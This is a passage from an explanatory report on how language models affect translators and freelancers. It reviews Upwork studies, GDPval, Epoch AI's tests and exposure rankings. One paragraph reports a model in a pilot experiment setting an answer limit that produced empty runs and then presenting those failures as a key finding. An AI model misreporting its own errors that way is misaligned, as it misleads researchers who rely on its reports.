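Demand for regular translation fell by an amount the researchers call economically meaningful, but they detected no effect on transcreation. They could have missed a small effect if there were few transcreation jobs. According to an earlier summary of the research, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, the drop was in languages that Google's new system could translate, so a general decline in demand for translation is an unlikely explanation. The working paper *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* reports that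 individual translators also had fewer transactions. Total employment of American translators and interpreters was growing at the time, which suggests that the effect was earlier or stronger on platforms than in the rest of the profession.

The final study repeats the analysis for 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. Demand fell for both kinds of work, and by substantially more than before. In 2017 a translator could reasonably have moved into transcreation to avoid competition from machines, but this work stayed protected for only about five years.

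### Writing and translation after ChatGPT

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci and colleagues, 2025) compared job posts for writing and coding with posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, the writing and coding posts had fallen by 21 per cent relative to the others. The study used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The breakdown by type of work in the table below comes from the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

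*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) covers over three million freelance job posts, from about a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after, sorted into 116 kinds of work. Total demand rose after the release, but only for work that ChatGPT complemented or didn't affect. The figures for particular jobs come from *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a summary of the study by the research institute CSH.

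Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, compared work more exposed to language models with work less exposed to them from September 2021 to August 2023. They report a 22.1 per cent fall in posts, but that figure is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a fall of about 20 per cent.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
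| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for writing | −30% |
| | Posts for software and web development | −21% |
| | Posts for engineering | −10% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts for translating Western languages | −30% |
| | Posts for translating other languages | about −20% |
| | Posts for writing "About Us" pages | −50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Posts in more exposed work | −20% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Business-writing jobs filled | −24% |
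| | Language-tutoring and interpreting jobs filled | −18% |

The researchers used different comparison groups and still found similar losses for writers and translators, so demand for this work very likely did fall. The smaller decline for non-Western languages makes sense, since models were worse at translating many of them.

Freelancers left these markets more slowly than clients did. Liu and colleagues found that bids fell by about 15 per cent, but jobs fell by more, so each remaining job attracted about 15 per cent more bids. The total value of transactions fell by about 27 per cent.

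The newest figures suggest that the decline in writing continued. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared posts on Upwork with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Content writing now makes up 14.5 per cent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations and 1.3 per cent of Upwork posts. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in how people see AI's effect on freelancers. They present the results as descriptive, not as proof that ChatGPT caused the fall.

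### Losses for translators, gains for web developers

Qiao and colleagues also followed individual freelancers, comparing May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. They matched translators and web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT had barely affected. Translators took on 9.0 per cent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release and earned 29.7 per cent less. Web developers took on 6.4 per cent more jobs and earned 66.5 per cent more.

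The directions of the estimated effects are more reliable than their sizes. The estimates use logarithms, but most freelancers have no jobs in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually solve this by adding 1 to every number first. If Qiao and colleagues did that, the 9 per cent fall applies to the number of jobs plus 1. The average is 0.43 translation jobs a month, so the fall is 9 per cent of 1.43, which is 0.13 jobs, or about 30 per cent of 0.43. The drop in jobs may have been as large as the drop in earnings.

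For developers, the same method can overstate the gain in earnings. Suppose a developer's chance of earning $1,000 in a given month rises from 20 to 27 per cent. Average earnings rise by 35 per cent, but the method gives 62 per cent, or 124 per cent if payments are recorded in cents. When Qiao and colleagues built the comparison group differently, all four effects roughly halved but kept their direction.

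Hui, Reshef and Zhou found much smaller losses, summarised in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned 5 per cent less. The researchers measured freelancers' contracts and earnings, not clients' posts, and the two can differ if some freelancers leave and others take on their work.

### The inflection-point model

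*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, points out that freelancers often use the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. Qiao and colleagues built a model in which the two uses have opposite effects on freelancers, to explain how one release could hurt translators and help web developers.

In the model, n freelancers offer the same service, and AI can do a share a of the tasks in each job. A job that would cost the freelancer c in effort without AI costs (1 − a)c with it. The price depends on how many jobs all the freelancers together take on:

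p = S(a) − b × (total jobs)

S(a) is the most any client would pay, and b is how quickly the price falls as freelancers offer more work. S(a) falls as AI improves, because more clients do the work themselves. It falls slowly at first and then faster, as clients learn from one another and companies build specialised software.

Each freelancer chooses the number of jobs that brings the most profit, given what the others do. The result is

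jobs per freelancer = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1)).

Each freelancer's profit is b times the square of the number of jobs they do, so jobs and profit rise and fall together. A small improvement in AI raises both as long as it lowers the cost of a job by more than it lowers S(a). The two reductions are equal at the inflection point, and every improvement after that lowers both jobs and profit.

Suppose there are four freelancers, c is $40, b is 1 and S(a) = 100 − 50a². Each extra percentage point of tasks that AI can do saves a freelancer 40 cents per job. It also lowers S(a) by about 20 cents when AI does 20 per cent of the tasks, 40 cents at 40 per cent and 60 cents at 60 per cent. The inflection point is at 40 per cent, where the saving equals the fall in S(a).

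| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost of a job | Price | Jobs per freelancer | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $52.00 | 12.0 | $624 | $144 |
| 40% | $24 | $37.60 | 13.6 | $511 | $185 |
| 80% | $8 | $20.00 | 12.0 | $240 | $144 |
| 100% | $0 | $10.00 | 10.0 | $100 | $100 |

Profit subtracts the value of the freelancer's own effort from income, so in this example freelancers are better off at 40 per cent even though they earn less. With other numbers, income can rise before the inflection point. But the price of a job falls whatever the numbers, which is hard to reconcile with web developers' earnings rising by far more than their number of jobs. Either the 66.5 per cent figure is much too high or the jobs got bigger.

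Qiao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had already passed the inflection point for translation when it was released, because it could do most of the tasks in a typical job. In web development, it could check code and look up functions but couldn't finish a project.

The researchers tested their model on 13 markets after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The model predicts that a market that lost from the first version of ChatGPT won't gain from a better one, and none did. But only three markets had lost from the first version (translation, business writing, and language tutoring and interpreting), so only those three could have contradicted the prediction. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall after GPT-4, all three would have fallen one time in eight.

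They also conclude that GPT-4 pushed corporate law, financial planning, information security and online community management past their inflection points. The evidence is weak. The number of jobs fell in all four markets after GPT-4, but the change could easily be chance in law and community management, and was only marginally significant in financial planning and information security.

### Do programmers fit the model?

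Other studies of almost the same months contradict the gain for web developers. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for software and web development fell by about a fifth. Liu and colleagues found that posts for programming fell by about 18 per cent and posts for other exposed work by about 21 per cent, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

Using construction design as the comparison group may explain much of this disagreement. Ten of the 13 markets that Qiao and colleagues studied gained relative to it. Photographers had the largest gain in jobs, more than three times that of web developers on a logarithmic scale, although ChatGPT could do very little to help someone take photographs. A slump in construction design would produce this pattern. If photographers had been the comparison group, web developers would probably have shown a loss, and the losses of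 translators and writers would have looked even larger.

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, web development's share of Upwork posts fell by almost two percentage points, the largest fall of any category that Chin and colleagues list. This fits the inflection-point model, since AI agents had become much better at building websites. But mobile app development, which agents can also do, had the largest gain, 2.27 points. Corporate and contract law gained half a point, although GPT-4 had supposedly pushed it past its inflection point three years earlier and models had improved greatly since. Financial planning did lose share, by a tenth of a point.

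These are shares of all posts, so growth in one category lowers the others' shares even if their own numbers hold steady. The total also shrank between 2023 and 2025, so a category could gain share while its number of posts fell. The figures give the model little support, though they don't refute it.

Differences in the elasticity of demand explain the results about as well as an inflection point does. If elasticity is above 1 for apps but below 1 for translations, the same tool can give app developers more work and translators less. With elastic demand, app developers could keep gaining as AI improves, whereas in the inflection-point model they must eventually lose. But that loss follows from the model's assumption that better AI only ever drives clients away at a given price.

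AI also brings freelancers new clients, some with work that hardly existed before 2022. Chin and colleagues found that posts for AI-related work, such as connecting a model to a company's software, had fixed budgets 52 per cent higher than comparable posts. Hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, so the higher budgets seem to reflect larger projects more than better pay.

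Chin and colleagues compared ChatGPT use with changes in Upwork share across 63 categories of work. In 43 of them, the pattern fit simple substitution. Categories for which people used ChatGPT relatively often lost share, while those for which they used it less gained share. Another 14 lost share despite relatively little ChatGPT use, so something else must have reduced demand for them. The remaining six gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use.

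The inflection-point model is still useful for understanding why the same tool can help a freelancer one year and hurt them the next. Its main weakness is that nobody can measure a market's inflection point in advance. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes no quantitative predictions, so a programmer can't use it to decide when to change careers.

### Did skill protect freelancers?

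In Merali's experiment, slower translators gained more from a model than faster ones. If a model narrows the gap in quality between freelancers, clients have less reason to pay for the best. Hui, Reshef and Zhou's findings fit this pattern. According to Brookings, contracts and earnings fell especially sharply for experienced freelancers who offered better work at higher prices.

Qiao and colleagues report something similar for translators. Jobs fell by 13.6 per cent for those with more past jobs than the median, and by 4.3 per cent for the others. But adding 1 to the job counts could create this difference by itself. If everyone loses a fifth of their work, someone who goes from 2 jobs a month to 1.6 shows a fall of 13 per cent, and someone who goes from 0.2 to 0.16 shows a fall of 3 per cent. So this result is weak evidence that experienced translators did worse.

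The longest study so far also finds that skill matters less. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used the profiles and hourly rates of 49,610 freelancers to predict how much work each would get, and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the importance of education, experience, reputation and the rest of the profile fell by 7.8 per cent in the work most exposed to AI, relative to work with no exposure. The importance of price rose by 1.1 per cent. Freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. The changes were largest near the end of the period.

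These percentages measure how well profiles and prices predict demand, so the 7.8 per cent figure is not a fall in skilled freelancers' pay. Most of the profile information and all the hourly rates date from March 2026. A writer who cut their rate in 2024 would therefore appear to have always charged the lower rate, although Siddiq and Zhang found that rates change little. Siddiq and Zhang also can't fully separate a change in how clients choose from a change in the jobs they post, as UCLA Anderson Review notes. If clients now use ChatGPT for simple jobs and post different ones, the profiles that win contracts may change too.

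Skill seems to help more in work that models complement. Teutloff and colleagues, as summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that in fields such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. A client who wants to build a product with AI probably needs someone who already understands the technology.

Skilled freelancers also changed fields more easily. Liu and colleagues found that freelancers in exposed work shifted their bids towards programming, which pays about 44 per cent more per job on the platform and had become easier to enter because of ChatGPT. Among those with a perfect rating, programming's share of the skills in the jobs they bid on rose by 7 percentage points relative to freelancers in less exposed work, from a base of 36 per cent. Among everyone else it rose by 1.4 points. This second group is mostly people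 with no ratings, so the comparison is largely between established freelancers and newcomers.

Freelancers who kept relying on exposed work without making this move lost about a fifth of their monthly platform earnings, while those who moved had no significant loss. Those who moved may already have been more able or more determined, so a translator who copied them might not do as well. The freelancers who moved were also entering a field where demand was falling and more people were competing for each job.

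## GDPval: model work compared with experts' in 44 occupations

Job posts show which work clients stopped buying, but not whether a model could have done it well. In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of models' work directly. They gave models tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals to compare the results with an experienced person's work, without being told which was which. As in the WMT contest, the models competed with a human, but the work included spreadsheets, slide decks, diagrams and videos.

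### How OpenAI chose the occupations

The researchers chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. From each sector they took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to five. GPT-4o classified every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of the total, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

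The 44 occupations do not include translators. Based on the employment and mean pay given earlier, interpreters and translators on American payrolls earn about $3.5 billion a year in total. Translation companies belong to professional services, where the fifth and last place went to project managers, with $109 billion. Concierges ($1.8 billion) and private detectives ($2.4 billion) earn less in total than translators but were included because their sectors had less competition. The included occupations closest to translation are editors, journalists and lawyers.

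Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. This selection suits tracking the most expensive models but is less useful to someone who wants to know about ordinary office work.

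### From an editor's brief to a grade

Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. They had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the results are based on those.

Suppose an editor submits a past job, which was to cut a 3,000-word feature to 1,200 words in the magazine's house style. The editor writes the request, attaches the article and the style guide, and supplies a finished version. OpenAI's models then screen the task for problems, such as being too simple. Human reviewers check it next, and one of them, another editor, confirms that a colleague could do the job from the files provided. Tasks averaged five human reviews. The reviewers also check how long the job takes. At five hours and $36 an hour, this one would be worth $180,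 close to the median for the public set.

Each model does the task three times, and three editors grade each attempt against the human version, which makes nine comparisons per model. Suppose one attempt reads beautifully but, at 1,450 words, is too long for a magazine with a fixed page to print without another cut. If two graders prefer the human version and the third calls it a tie, the model still gets one win or tie out of three for that attempt.

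As in the Last Translation Benchmark, the person who set the task also produced the human answer, which probably gives the human side an advantage. The grading wasn't perfectly blind either, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

### The results from 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time, from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o to 39.0 per cent for GPT-5. Since a competitor's model came first in OpenAI's own test, there's little reason to suspect favouritism. All of these models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

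The results by sector don't show models doing best at language work. Patwardhan and colleagues single out government, retail and wholesale trade as sectors where the strongest models came close to the experts, and none of these includes the editors, journalists or lawyers. GPT-5 had the best results when the product was plain text, and Claude for every other type of file, including slides and spreadsheets. But Patwardhan and colleagues describe the overall win rates as low, so models hadn't caught up with experts in all work that produces text. These results are weak evidence about any one occupation, because five public tasks for each are too few to rank editors against lawyers.

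### Expert grades, automatic grades and ratings

Each comparison took an expert over an hour on average, so grading one model on the whole public set takes about 2,000 hours. OpenAI therefore also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. The researchers scored each grade as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's work, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Average agreement was 71 per cent between two experts and 66 per cent between the automatic grader and an expert, compared with an expected 50 per cent for two people who chose a winner by tossing a coin.

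Although the difference is only five points, the automatic grader did worse on OpenAI's more capable models, which fits LLM judges' tendency to favour their own output. The problem was much larger on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects. Its developers adjusted an automatic judge until its acceptance rate matched human evaluators' on older models, at about 3 per cent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automatic grade can therefore be useful for comparing two models but very misleading about whether a client would accept the work.

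The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a separate score, GDPval-AA. A language model compares models' work on the public tasks, and the company turns the results into a rating like those of chess players. A model with a higher rating beats other models more often, but the rating is not the percentage of tasks on which the model matches an expert.

### Why the models' work lost

Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files or use the data they were given. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86 per cent of its PowerPoint files had serious layout errors.

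Some of these problems were easy to fix. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64 per cent, and the model's win rate rose by five points. The instruction wasn't specific to any task, so part of the gap in 2025 came from the model's failure to check its work.

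Another group of experts then judged how bad GPT-5's losing entries were. About 29 per cent were unfit for use, including 3 per cent that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23 per cent of cases, the second expert thought the model's version was better. The remaining 48 per cent or so were acceptable but weaker than the human's.

These ratings make GPT-5 look much more useful than its headline score does. If 61 per cent of its entries lost and 71 per cent of those were usable, then about 82 per cent of all its work was usable (39 + 0.61 × 71). This estimate assumes that every winning entry was usable, but nobody re-examined those entries, and some experts would presumably have rejected a few.

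GPT-5 made catastrophic errors in just under 2 per cent of all tasks, or one in 55. A typical task takes an expert about a day, so someone who handed in everything GPT-5 produced at that pace would make a catastrophic mistake about every 11 weeks. Few employers would keep a person with that record, however good the rest of their work was.

### Is a model a hundred times faster and cheaper?

GDPval is also the source of the claim that models do expert work about 100 times faster and more cheaply. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, so it took about 4.5 minutes and cost 76 cents. However, this comparison counts a task as finished even if the file the model produced is useless.

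Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if an expert checks the model's work and does the task from scratch when it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R the time to check its work, w the share of its work that passes and H the expert's time for the whole task. Checking took 109 minutes on average. For GPT-5, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. The same sum for cost gives $307, a saving of 15 per cent.

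The first two rows of the table and the last are the paper's results. The other two use the same formula and GPT-5's speed.

| Case | Work that passes | Minutes per task | Speed relative to an expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a check | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87× |
| GPT-5, with a check | 39% | 360 | 1.12× |
| GPT-5, if usable but weaker work also passes | 82% | 185 | 2.2× |
| All work passes the check | 100% | 114 | 3.6× |
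| GPT-5, with no check | – | 4.5 | 90× |

Using GPT-4o made experts slower, because they spent 109 minutes checking work that they then mostly had to redo. A model as fast as GPT-5 has to pass the check in about 28 per cent of cases before it saves any time. Even with a model that never failed, experts would be only 3.6 times faster if they still spent that long checking, and they could get close to 90 times faster only if they stopped checking.

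The formula understates the time saved in one way, since an expert can often repair a weak draft, as post-editors do, instead of starting again. If repairs took half as long as the whole task, GPT-5 would make experts 1.7 times faster. The researchers also left out the time normally spent reviewing a human's work.

The formula is too optimistic in other ways. The graders could compare the model's work with another version of the same job, which makes an omission much easier to spot. An expert at work would have only the model's version. The formula also assumes that experts always recognise good work and leave it alone. Merali's consultants apparently didn't, since they handed in worse work than the best models produced alone. The formula also leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors that experts miss. If they missed one in ten of GPT-5's catastrophic errors, the average saving of $54 a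 task would disappear once each missed error cost more than about $30,000.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered asking the model again after each failure. With GPT-5, this makes the work 1.39 times faster if the expert can keep trying indefinitely. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 39 per cent chance of success. If the model always succeeded on 39 per cent of tasks and never on the others, each new attempt at a failed task would waste another 114 minutes. Actual results probably fall between these two cases, since an expert can also improve the request after seeing what went wrong.

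### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Employers don't usually write a complete brief for every job. In the October round of tests by researchers at Epoch AI, six models got 11 tasks with about as much background as a new hire would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help.

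In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November round with newer models, in which Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

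*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a model scoring 82 per cent may have done less than 82 per cent of the work, because it may be meeting the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the report might have believed it, and the rest of the experiment would have been worthless however neatly the results were formatted.

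As with the hospital leaflets, the average can also be good even when few results are free of faults. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 82 per cent of the time will meet all ten in only 14 per cent of cases. At 95 per cent per requirement, it will meet all ten in 60 per cent of cases, and at 99 per cent, in 90 per cent. Steady progress could therefore suddenly increase the number of tasks a firm can hand over to a model.

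Epoch's result also has a selection effect. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they drop each task that models learn to do, models will always fail the remaining ones. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is therefore evidence about the harder parts of Epoch's work. The staff also set the standard for jobs they would otherwise do themselves, so they may have been strict.

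### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours. The average project took more than 25 hours, over three times the average in GDPval. Human evaluators compare the model's files with the paid professional's. The headline score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

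In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety, which helped to develop the test; Import AI (2026) and The Decoder report 16.1. The best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored 8.3. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which may well score higher.

The examples show what a client would object to. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models until one examined the prongs that hold the stone. Another wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would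 not have noticed these faults until the builder needed the model.

Fable 5 could use more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours, and a second AI agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The computing budget was $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each successful project would have cost about $950, including the cost of failed attempts, while the professionals' work was worth an average of $600. Most attempts stayed under the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but still far above GDPval's 76 cents per task.

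### Why the tests disagree

In the autumn of 2025, the best scores were 47.6 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests measure whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's, so newer models or a different official standard can't fully explain the gap.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | Match or beat an expert's work on a fully described task | 47.6% of comparisons |
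| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Match or beat a freelancer's work on a whole project | 15.8% of projects |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Meet every requirement for an employee's work | No tasks (82% of requirements) |

Differences in the type of work probably explain much of the gap. The freelance projects include a lot of 3D design, architecture, video and audio, where the model must use specialised software and judge how the result looks or sounds. More of GDPval's tasks produce a document or spreadsheet.

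Task length seems to matter less than one might expect. Models did best on GDPval tasks that took experts under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with length. Models could produce some digital art or code in minutes when a person would need hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

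Context makes a clearer difference. GDPval's requests specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length by removing such details, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out what it needed. The models in Epoch's test had to work this out all the time, without being able to ask for help as a new employee might ask a colleague which of two files is current.

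Changing the standard of acceptance can also move a score by tens of points when the work stays the same, as GPT-5's scores of 39 and 82 per cent show. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a much larger MIT project, found the same effect. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of models' results on text-based tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that on a scale from 1 to 9, models scored at least 7, meaning usable without edits, in about 65 per cent of tasks by late 2025. Their chance of scoring 9, meaning superior work, never rose above 50 per cent. Two firms could therefore test the same model and reach opposite decisions if one needs a routine summary and the other sells its reports to demanding clients.

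Models score lowest when only fully solved tasks count. In AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3 per cent of the tasks, according to The Decoder. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that appear only when several sources are combined. These errors are harder to find, so a better model's work doesn't necessarily take less time to check.

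### A good file and a finished job

None of these tests covers a whole occupation. GDPval's public set touches on 208 of 1,470 relevant tasks in O*NET. It leaves out work that requires talking to people, using a company's own software, seeing personal data or knowing things nobody has written down. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that models that improve on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index should also become more useful in practice, but that even high scores wouldn't mean a model could do a digital job from start to finish.

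A GDPval task to translate a manual would include the source text, the glossary, the manual's earlier version and the answers to every question the translator would have sent the author. A current model might well match an expert on that task. Someone would still have had to think of those questions and get them answered. A translation for an immigration court would also need someone to sign for its accuracy.

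## Exposure rankings: which occupations they single out and whether they predict job losses

Having experts grade models' work, as in GDPval, is too slow for ranking every occupation, so researchers who want a full ranking use evidence that is faster to collect. Some read descriptions of tasks and judge whether a model could help, while others look at what people already ask chatbots to do. Writing and other language work score highly by both methods, and the press has often treated the rankings as lists of jobs that will disappear.

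### Judging tasks by their descriptions

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, assessed the tasks that O*NET lists for about 1,000 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without a loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They labelled a task E1, or directly exposed, if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would take software built around the model, such as a program that searches a company's files, and E0 if neither would save enough time.

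They then calculated three scores for each occupation. Alpha (α) counts only the E1 tasks, and zeta (ζ) counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. Beta (β), the one they mainly use, gives E2 tasks half weight, because somebody still has to invest in the software. Suppose a job has ten tasks, of which four are directly exposed, four are exposed with extra software and two are not exposed:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
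|---|---|---|
| α | 4 / 10 | 0.4 |
| β | (4 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 | 0.6 |
| ζ | (4 + 4) / 10 | 0.8 |

A headline writer could truthfully call this job 40, 60 or 80 per cent exposed. The scores also depend on how much weight each task gets. For most of their occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the others. If the four directly exposed tasks were the core ones, the three scores would rise to 0.57, 0.71 and 0.86. None of these figures accounts for the hours a worker spends on each task.

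By the β score, about 80 per cent of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent are in occupations with more than half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure to include both technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them, so these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

The ratings came from the researchers, from people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI, and from GPT-4. Few of the human raters had done the jobs they rated. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed for about 81 per cent of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75 per cent by chance, because both rated only about 15 per cent of tasks as directly exposed. Their averages for whole occupations matched much more closely. The ranking of occupations is therefore more trustworthy than the label on any single task, although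 it has oddities, such as reasonably high exposure for barbers.

### Counting what people use a chatbot for

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, used data on real use rather than guesses. It analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the free chatbot Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, which are broad enough for many occupations to share. It matched what the user wanted to achieve and what Copilot did separately.

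The researchers then combined three measures into an "AI applicability score", on which interpreters and translators came first:

| Measure | Meaning | Interpreters and translators |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the job, weighted by importance, in activities that each make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use | 0.980 |
| Completion | Share of the conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task | 0.883 |
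| Scope | Share of the conversations in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity | 0.568 |
| Applicability score | The three measures combined | 0.492 |

For each covered activity, they multiply its weight in the job by its completion and scope figures, then add up the results. For translators, multiplying the three averages gives the same answer, 0.98 × 0.883 × 0.568 = 0.49.

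The completion figure is weak evidence of translation quality, because a small OpenAI model rated whether Copilot had completed the task. In a later check on other conversations, the model's ratings agreed poorly with people's ratings, which also agreed poorly with one another. Such a model could easily count the mistranslation involving nurses in the Last Translation Benchmark as a completed task.

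The data also don't show who was using Copilot. A tourist who asks for a menu translation contributes to translators' coverage just as a law firm does. Interpreters are classed in the same occupation as translators, so requests to a text chatbot can raise the score of people who interpret in courtrooms. The researchers remove physical tasks from part of the calculation, but they define these as tasks that involve touching or moving something, which doesn't exclude interpreting at a bedside.

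The two methods still produce similar rankings, with an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 between Microsoft's scores and the share of directly exposed tasks. Their results differ more on pay. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were more exposed, while the correlation between Microsoft's score and wages was only 0.13. Much of that difference comes from low-paid sales and office jobs, which count heavily in the weighted results because they employ millions of people.

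### The "98 per cent replacement rate"

A much more alarming figure for translators has circulated in the Chinese press. An August 2026 article by 极客新语 (2026), an account on the web portal Sina, says Goldman Sachs found that AI could replace interpreters and translators at a rate of 98 per cent. The article, *外语学科最容易被AI取代？* ("Are foreign languages the subject AI will replace most easily?"), ends with a note that AI generated the text. The claim has a footnote number, but the article has no list of sources, and no Goldman report with the figure has been found.

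The figure is probably Microsoft's coverage of 0.980. The number and the combined occupation are the same, and interpreters and translators are at or near the top in both cases. Microsoft's ranking had also reached Chinese readers by then. Fortune China (2026) reported in February that the list had spread quickly online and that many workers took it to show the jobs at highest risk. But nobody has documented how the coverage figure became a replacement rate or how Goldman's name became attached to it. A language model may also have invented the statistic, in which case the match would be a coincidence.

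The original number means that activities that turn up fairly often in Copilot conversations make up 98 per cent of the job, weighted by importance rather than hours. A task that workers rate 5 for importance counts four times as much as an equally relevant task they rate 3. The threshold for "fairly often" is low, at 0.05 per cent of use, which is equivalent to one conversation in 2,000.

The share of American workers with half of their work covered would range from almost none with a threshold of 1 per cent of use to almost all with a threshold of 0.01 per cent. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to compare occupations.

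Calculating a replacement rate would require data on how many translators employers and clients had stopped paying, and the study has none. The employment figures Microsoft used show 51,560 interpreters and translators in May 2023, and the number of employees barely changed over the next two years. If AI had replaced 98 per cent of them, about 1,000 would have been left.

English-language outlets misread the study too. Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* attributes that threat to Microsoft's research in its headline. The researchers replied in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* that their study draws no conclusions about jobs being eliminated and that the paper had explicitly warned against that reading.

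### Occupations that resemble translation

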